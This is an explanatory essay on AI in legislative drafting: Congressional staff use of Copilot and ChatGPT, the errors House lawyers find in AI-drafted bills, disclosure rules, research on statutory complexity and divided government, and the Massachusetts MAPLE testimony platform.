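By 2026, the US Congress was also using AI in its ordinary work. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by the following August, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for hearings.

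Much of what staff write goes to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn proposals into proper bills. They do for the House what the drafting section did for Rosário, and AI seems to be making their job harder. A person who has advised the office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. The Next Web summarizes the typical errors:

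- AI has trouble telling whether a program should use a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.
- It may define "state" as the 50 states only, which can shut Washington, D.C., and tribal nations out of a federal program.
- It cites the wrong parts of existing law.

A legislator skimming the text could easily miss all three. They also differ from what the 2023 warning described, because nobody intends them or profits from them.

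The evidence that these drafts are overwhelming the office is mixed. Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests, but that covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months of this Congress, the office received 23,239 requests, 5.7 percent more than in the same period of the previous one. If AI is adding much work, it is probably by making each draft slower to fix. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March that he expected AI to increase the office's workload in the near term, and that text from outsiders, "human or computer", often takes much longer to revise.

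The office's Comparative Print Suite, a narrower tool, has caused less trouble. It uses language-processing software to show how a bill would change existing law. When it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, whereas a chatbot would usually give an answer anyway.

### The rules on AI drafting

House guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalize it. It also forbids them to put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes or use AI for personnel decisions. Staff who break the rules could in theory lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone. Most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know the rules.

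It is unclear what the rule against finalizing legislation with AI requires. Rosário submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged, but under a similar rule he could have argued that he made the final decision by reading it and choosing to keep it. None of the restrictions The Washington Post lists requires disclosing AI drafting to colleagues or the public. One congressional staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it because it still feels taboo.

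The public has sometimes learned of AI use by accident. In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed a summary of a defense amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna said that most staff use AI and that her office had used it for the summary but not the amendment. She had broken no House rule. Politico also reported that no bill voted on in either chamber has been found to be entirely AI-written, but AI use is disclosed so rarely that there could still have been one.

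Some offices have made stricter rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, requires AI training, bars staff from using AI to generate final products such as floor speeches, and holds unannounced spot checks. In the states, McNally reports that the share of staff using AI more than doubled, while the share of offices with a formal policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent. Idaho's legislative staff agency issued guidance in April 2026 that requires staff to check every figure and statement by hand.

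Washington State's legislature is redrafting its AI policy and has to decide whether the prompts that staff type into chatbots are public records. Treating them as public records could be the most effective disclosure rule. A journalist or an opponent could then request the prompts and compare what a legislator asked for with what ended up in the bill, without relying on the sponsor's account.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voters' approval. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it.

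Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that, and the Porto Alegre ordinance shows why it would be difficult. ChatGPT wrote all of the ordinance and introduced one important clause, but Rosário chose the subject and decided to keep the clause, and 36 people voted for it. A court could reasonably decide either way. The amendment might also give companies a new way to attack laws they dislike, by claiming that a chatbot had made the real decisions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban would have to specify precisely what it forbids and for whom.

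### A constitution for the US Virgin Islands

Sanders and Schneier have meanwhile paid more attention to uses of AI that bring the public into politics. In 2026 they published a series in The Renovator on real examples of democratic technology, starting with Team Mirai, a digital democracy party in Japan. The fifth essay, *How AI Is Helping to Write a New Constitution in the US Virgin Islands* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), appeared in September and extends the subject from a water-meter ordinance to a constitution, the highest law a territory can write for itself.

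The U.S. Virgin Islands have operated since 1954 under the Revised Organic Act, a federal law, and a convention is now drafting a constitution to replace it. Richard Albert, a University of Texas law professor advising the convention, told delegates that the draft needed tightening, according to V.I. Consortium's *V.I. Constitution Draft Called Historic but Legally Risky as Advisor Urges Delegates*. He warned of federal objections, costly lawsuits, internal contradictions and court rulings the delegates never intended. Such problems would do far more damage in a constitution than in an ordinance, since constitutions are usually much harder to amend.

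Low public participation is also a problem for the convention, and better drafting can't solve it. University of Michigan's *Report finds most support V.I. Constitutional Convention, despite low public awareness* draws on the views of nearly 700 residents, and one of its researchers said the process had a much better chance of succeeding if more of the community took part. In a paper on AI and constitutional design, Albert and Frazier argue that the steps in making a constitution need different degrees of public participation, and that AI could prudently help with some of them. Looking for contradictions between articles is probably one of those steps, because delegates can check each contradiction the AI finds. Choosing which rights to include needs much more public involvement, and a chatbot could make that involvement easy to skip by producing a plausible list in seconds.

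## 2025–2026: Will AI make laws more complex and legislatures stronger?

In their January 2025 Lawfare essay, Sanders and Schneier predicted that AI would shift power from the executive branch to the legislature. When a statute leaves details open, an executive agency usually fills them in, which political scientists call delegation. Sanders and Schneier argued that legislators increasingly want to settle the details themselves but struggle to write such detailed laws. AI could write them with little effort. Congress would then delegate less, and the executive would lose the decisions that Congress wrote into statute.

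### The demand for detailed laws

Part of the demand comes from legislatures that are short of staff and rely on lobbyists for drafting. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of borrowed text in state bills without naming it. Their description best fits *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018), which covers nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. The researchers compared each bill with those that other states had passed earlier, using a formula from plagiarism detection:

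$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the number of times word $i$ appears in each bill. Bills with no words in common score 0, and bills with identical word counts score 1, which the researchers rescaled to 100. For each bill, they kept the score against its closest earlier match. Their model predicts a score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature by staff, session length and pay, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. Staff funding seemed the most likely reason, but that result lost statistical significance in a more robust version of the model.

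This is good evidence that thinly staffed legislatures copy more, but weaker evidence that they depend on lobbyists, because the researchers compared states' bills with one another and not with lobbyists' drafts. They do mention a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the error from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws. House lawyers now find the same kind of error in AI-drafted bills.

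Sanders and Schneier expect the demand in Congress to come from polarization and divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers. They report that significant laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex. The figure comes from *Power in Text* (Shaffer, 2020), a study of nearly all US laws from 1993 to 2014. Shaffer used software to find the actors each law names (officials, agencies and committees) and to link those that share a task or report to one another. Shaffer measured a law's complexity as the average number of links per actor.

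Suppose a foreign aid law makes the State and Defense Departments share a fund and requires the State Department to report to a committee of Congress. The State Department has two links and the others have one each, an average of 1.33. If the Defense Department must also report to the committee, every actor has two links and the average rises to 2. That one extra duty makes the law 50 percent more complex, even if it takes up a single line. (The example is loosely based on a 2009 law about aid to Pakistan that Shaffer discusses.)

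Shaffer's 65 percent therefore means that more bodies are involved in carrying out the law. The Lawfare argument depends on laws settling more of the policy's details, which such a law does not necessarily do. Extra reporting and approval duties still constrain the executive, because they slow agencies down and give opponents more grounds for lawsuits.

The figure also applies only to the 18 percent of laws important enough for a yearly review of Congress to mention. Among everyday laws, Shaffer found no significant difference between divided and unified government. Complex arrangements take a lot of work to design, so legislators may only bother when their constituents care about the issue. If AI does much of that work, legislators could start adding such constraints to everyday laws as well. Sanders and Schneier don't make this point, but it may strengthen the case that AI will matter.

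The pattern goes back further for major laws. *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (Farhang and Yaver, 2016) found that between 1947 and 2008, Congress tended to split a law's implementation among more bodies when government was divided.

Sanders and Schneier called divided government "a strong possibility in 2027", and the November 2026 elections produced it. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won both chambers and take control in January, while Donald Trump remains president. Congress wants more detailed laws under divided government, but they are also harder to pass because the president can veto a bill that takes away too much discretion. Shaffer cites earlier research showing that landmark laws pass at lower rates under divided government. Sanders and Schneier argue that passing fewer laws also makes bills longer,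 because legislators and lobbyists treat each one as a once-in-a-generation opportunity.

The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws in June 2024, when it overturned the Chevron doctrine, the rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under Chevron, Congress could leave a term vague and expect courts to accept the agency's reading. Now Congress has to settle the matter itself or explicitly delegate it to the agency. Sanders and Schneier thought laws would become more complex either way, but an explicit delegation can take one sentence. If Congress does neither, power shifts from agencies to the courts. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that companies also get a new argument against regulations they dislike.

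### What AI could add to a bill

An LLM can draw on thousands of pages at once and write about machinery for harvesting specialty crops as readily as about efficient street lights, whereas people specialize in a few subjects. Sanders and Schneier suggest that a single AI tool might help a legislative office as much as several extra staff, at far lower cost. A party that has just won power could use AI to revise a large body of law quickly, which might make policy more responsive to voters or simply less stable.

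AI could also check drafts. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that repeatedly lists the same kinds of disaster but leaves one out in one place. If one list omitted earthquakes, for instance, a reviewing tool would compare the lists and flag the difference. Someone would have to ask the sponsor whether the omission was deliberate, perhaps because another program covers earthquakes. The check is still worth having because, as they point out, a four-word mistake in the Affordable Care Act threatened health care for more than 7 million people in 2015.

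Noticing a missing word is easier than working out what the law does without it. Sanders has seen this at MAPLE, the Massachusetts testimony platform, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize bills. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Enhance Legislative Engagement* (Combaz, Mas and colleagues, 2024), which Sanders co-wrote, describes a bill that would make the state's public meeting law apply to one body by deleting it from the list of exempt bodies. Even after the team improved its instructions, the model often reported that the bill would add an exemption. In the tax code test in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, the same model found a contradiction with only one of three ways of prompting it.

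### How good are the drafts?

Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but research on how well AI drafts statutes is thin, and much of it tests other tasks. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) reports promising results from an experiment with ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul defense purchasing. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had the models analyze past reforms, predict legal challenges and suggest improvements. But notes on a bill can be useful even if some are wrong, because the reader can discard the bad ones, whereas an error in a statute stays in force until someone corrects it.

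In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), researchers gave six models 15 changes to Romanian law and asked for the most likely official justification of each. They scored the answers partly by similarity to the real justifications. A model can do well on this test by predicting what politicians would say, even if it can't write a sound law.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) is more directly about drafting and describes commercial models as having limited drafting ability. According to the paper, models with further training can produce impressive legal documents, especially in private law, which covers matters such as contracts.

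The most direct evidence is the complaint that House lawyers have to spend extra time fixing AI-drafted bills. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) draws on interviews with eight current and former officials. Given how recent the report is, old models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may also be part of the problem. A congressional staffer quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* puts much of the blame on people and organizations outside Congress who ask a chatbot for bill text. Some of them might once have sent a plain description of what they wanted, which a lawyer could have turned into a bill more easily.

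Wade Ballou, who headed the office until 2024, expects AI to miss important nuances. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) replies that congressional staff were missing them long before AI. It suggests that drafting expertise may have begun to decline as early as the 1970s, when committee chairs lost power. So it should be easier to judge AI drafts against what staff write now than against an ideal bill. A good test, which none of these studies ran, would give the office's lawyers unlabeled drafts by AI and by staff and time how long they take to fix each one.

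*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a review of Schneier and Sanders's book, makes the related complaint that the book catalogs AI products without evaluating how well they perform. The complaint also applies to the Lawfare essay, which admits that AI has yet to master complex legal issues but cites no test of a drafting tool.

### Laws that are vague on purpose

Better drafting tools will produce more detailed laws only if legislators want the detail. Sanders and Schneier concede that Congress has powerful incentives to be vague and leave hard decisions to others, such as agencies. A member who votes for "reasonable" limits on pollution can take credit for clean air and blame the agency for the costs.

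In a review of *Rewiring Democracy*, Robert Diab objects that Schneier and Sanders treat democracy too much as an information system that turns people's preferences into decisions. Legislators reach compromises through messy negotiations, and in common law countries they often leave key provisions ambiguous for courts to sort out. Diab thinks this "cannot be engineered away", so AI may matter less in lawmaking than the book suggests.

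*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how ambiguity helps a bill pass. If a clause has two possible meanings, each side can vote for the bill with its preferred meaning in mind. Open-ended language also lets a law adapt to unforeseen circumstances, though it makes the law harder to interpret and enforce.

An AI reviewer could easily mistake a compromise for a defect. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to list every legal ambiguity in 20 heavily debated Greek laws. It flagged 312, of which 45 percent were vague terms such as "appropriate measures" and 25 percent were matters left to future ministerial decisions. Some were probably oversights, but others may have been compromises needed to pass the law, and the model could not tell them apart from the text alone.

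AI might also upset these compromises even if nobody uses it for drafting. Both sides can accept an ambiguous clause only while each hopes its reading will win in court. If an AI could reliably predict the court's reading, the losing side would object before the vote. Laws might become more precise as a result, but legislatures might also pass fewer of them.

Diab's objection is strongest where Congress lacks agreement rather than expertise. Postell (2023), writing about why Congress delegates, argues that today's Congress lacks both, because it doesn't trust its committees to provide knowledge or its party leaders to build coalitions. AI could supply some of the knowledge. Schneier and Sanders imagine that each legislator might also build coalitions through an AI assistant that negotiates with many colleagues at once. Such an assistant might find trades that people would miss. But it would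 need information about what its legislator would secretly settle for, and party leaders, lobbyists and the company running the assistant would all like to have that information.

### Who gains power within the legislature?

A stronger legislature does not necessarily mean stronger individual legislators. In their December 2025 Merion West essay, Schneier and Sanders warn that legislators' offices will give up power if they use AI mainly to write the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into bills. They think an office can gain power by using AI to develop its member's own positions and hear from more constituents. They argue that democracies should use AI to decentralize power, but they consider it equally useful to people who want to concentrate it.

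AI drafting removes one reason for legislators to depend on lobbyists and leaders. But lobbyists still bring money, and leaders still have a large say in which bills get a vote, so even a bill that a legislator writes independently with an excellent AI could die in committee.

In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) repeat the prediction that AI will bring more complex laws and less deference to the executive, and they give it a chapter in Part III, on legislators. But their chapter on negotiating legislation ends by warning that AI will tend to concentrate influence "among the powerful elite" unless democracies prevent it (quoted in the review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*). The reviewer expects AI-assisted lawmaking to be "the status quo on steroids".

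Whether the reviewer is right depends partly on whether AI adds a fixed amount of help or multiplies what each person can do. Suppose a legislator has one aide and a lobbying firm has 20 people. If AI does the work of three extra people for each side, the firm's advantage falls from 20-to-1 to about 6-to-1. If AI instead triples what each person can do, the ratio stays at 20-to-1 and the gap grows from 19 people's work to 57. The Lawfare essay compares an AI tool to several extra staff, which fits the first case. The book says that more efficient use of resources "especially benefits those with the most resources", which is closer to the second. A basic chatbot subscription costs both sides about the same, which helps the legislator, but the firm has an advantage in checking the output because that takes lawyers.

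AI companies could gain power too. Schneier and Sanders worry about a dominant Big Tech product spreading through the courts, and the worry applies at least as well to legislatures, which write the rules for those companies. In the Lawfare essay, they list manipulation by AI developers among the risks of AI-written law, but say these risks are "not dramatically different from what we endure today". This seems to understate the danger of manipulation, because a lobbyist has to influence one bill at a time, whereas a biased model used by hundreds of offices could skew many bills at once, and opposing offices might rely on the same model.

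They also point out that AI-written law needs no change in procedure, because one assistant with a chatbot can write it. That helps explain why the practice spread so quickly, and it means nobody had to ask the public first. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs an AI consultancy, told McQue that the public has no ability to question how and why legislators used these tools.

### MAPLE and the public's side

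Sanders and the lawyer Matt Victor founded MAPLE, the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement, a volunteer-run project that tries to get legislators to hear from more people. Massachusetts legislators file more than 6,000 bills a year on average, and the state exempts its legislature from public records law, so the public has no guaranteed access to the testimony that committees receive. Elections put little pressure on members, since almost 60 percent of the winning candidates in 2022 had no opponent in either the primary or the general election.

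MAPLE publishes testimony and helps users send it to the right committee from their own email accounts. Human moderators review every submission, and there are no follower counts or comment threads to reward outrage. The AI features that Combaz and colleagues describe, many of them still in development in 2024, cover most of the process:

- An LLM summarizes each bill at several reading levels and tags it from a list of more than 250 topics.
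- A comparison tool shows a bill's changes inside the existing law, since Massachusetts bills are often just lists of insertions and deletions.
- A drafting assistant helps people write testimony, including in languages other than English.
- Another tool summarizes the testimony on a bill and cites the individual submissions, so that readers can check it.

The Renovator's *AI Supports Legislation By the People, For the People* also describes a planned tool for transcribing hearings. Victor calls summarizing public opinion for legislators "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting.

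MAPLE has carried little testimony so far. In its first year, it published 480 pieces from 78 people and organizations, about six each, or roughly one piece for every dozen bills filed in a typical year. Unless many more people take part, a summary of the testimony will mostly reflect a small group of frequent users. The platform could still help a legislator who would otherwise hear only from lobbyists.

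Long bills are a problem for MAPLE's summaries because omnibus bills can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and the model may miss important details. If AI makes statutes as intricate as Sanders and Schneier expect, the public will need these summaries more, but accurate ones will be harder to produce. MAPLE's code is open source, but its summaries used an OpenAI model, so it too depended on an AI company.

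The paper mainly recommends that governments and civic groups experiment thoughtfully with AI for public participation and favor approaches that build trust with users. It also recommends disclosing what an AI system does and where it falls short. A general warning may not be enough, because someone who read the reversed summary of the public meeting bill could have testified against a bill they supported. If MAPLE showed the marked-up law next to the summary, that reader might notice the mistake before writing to the committee.
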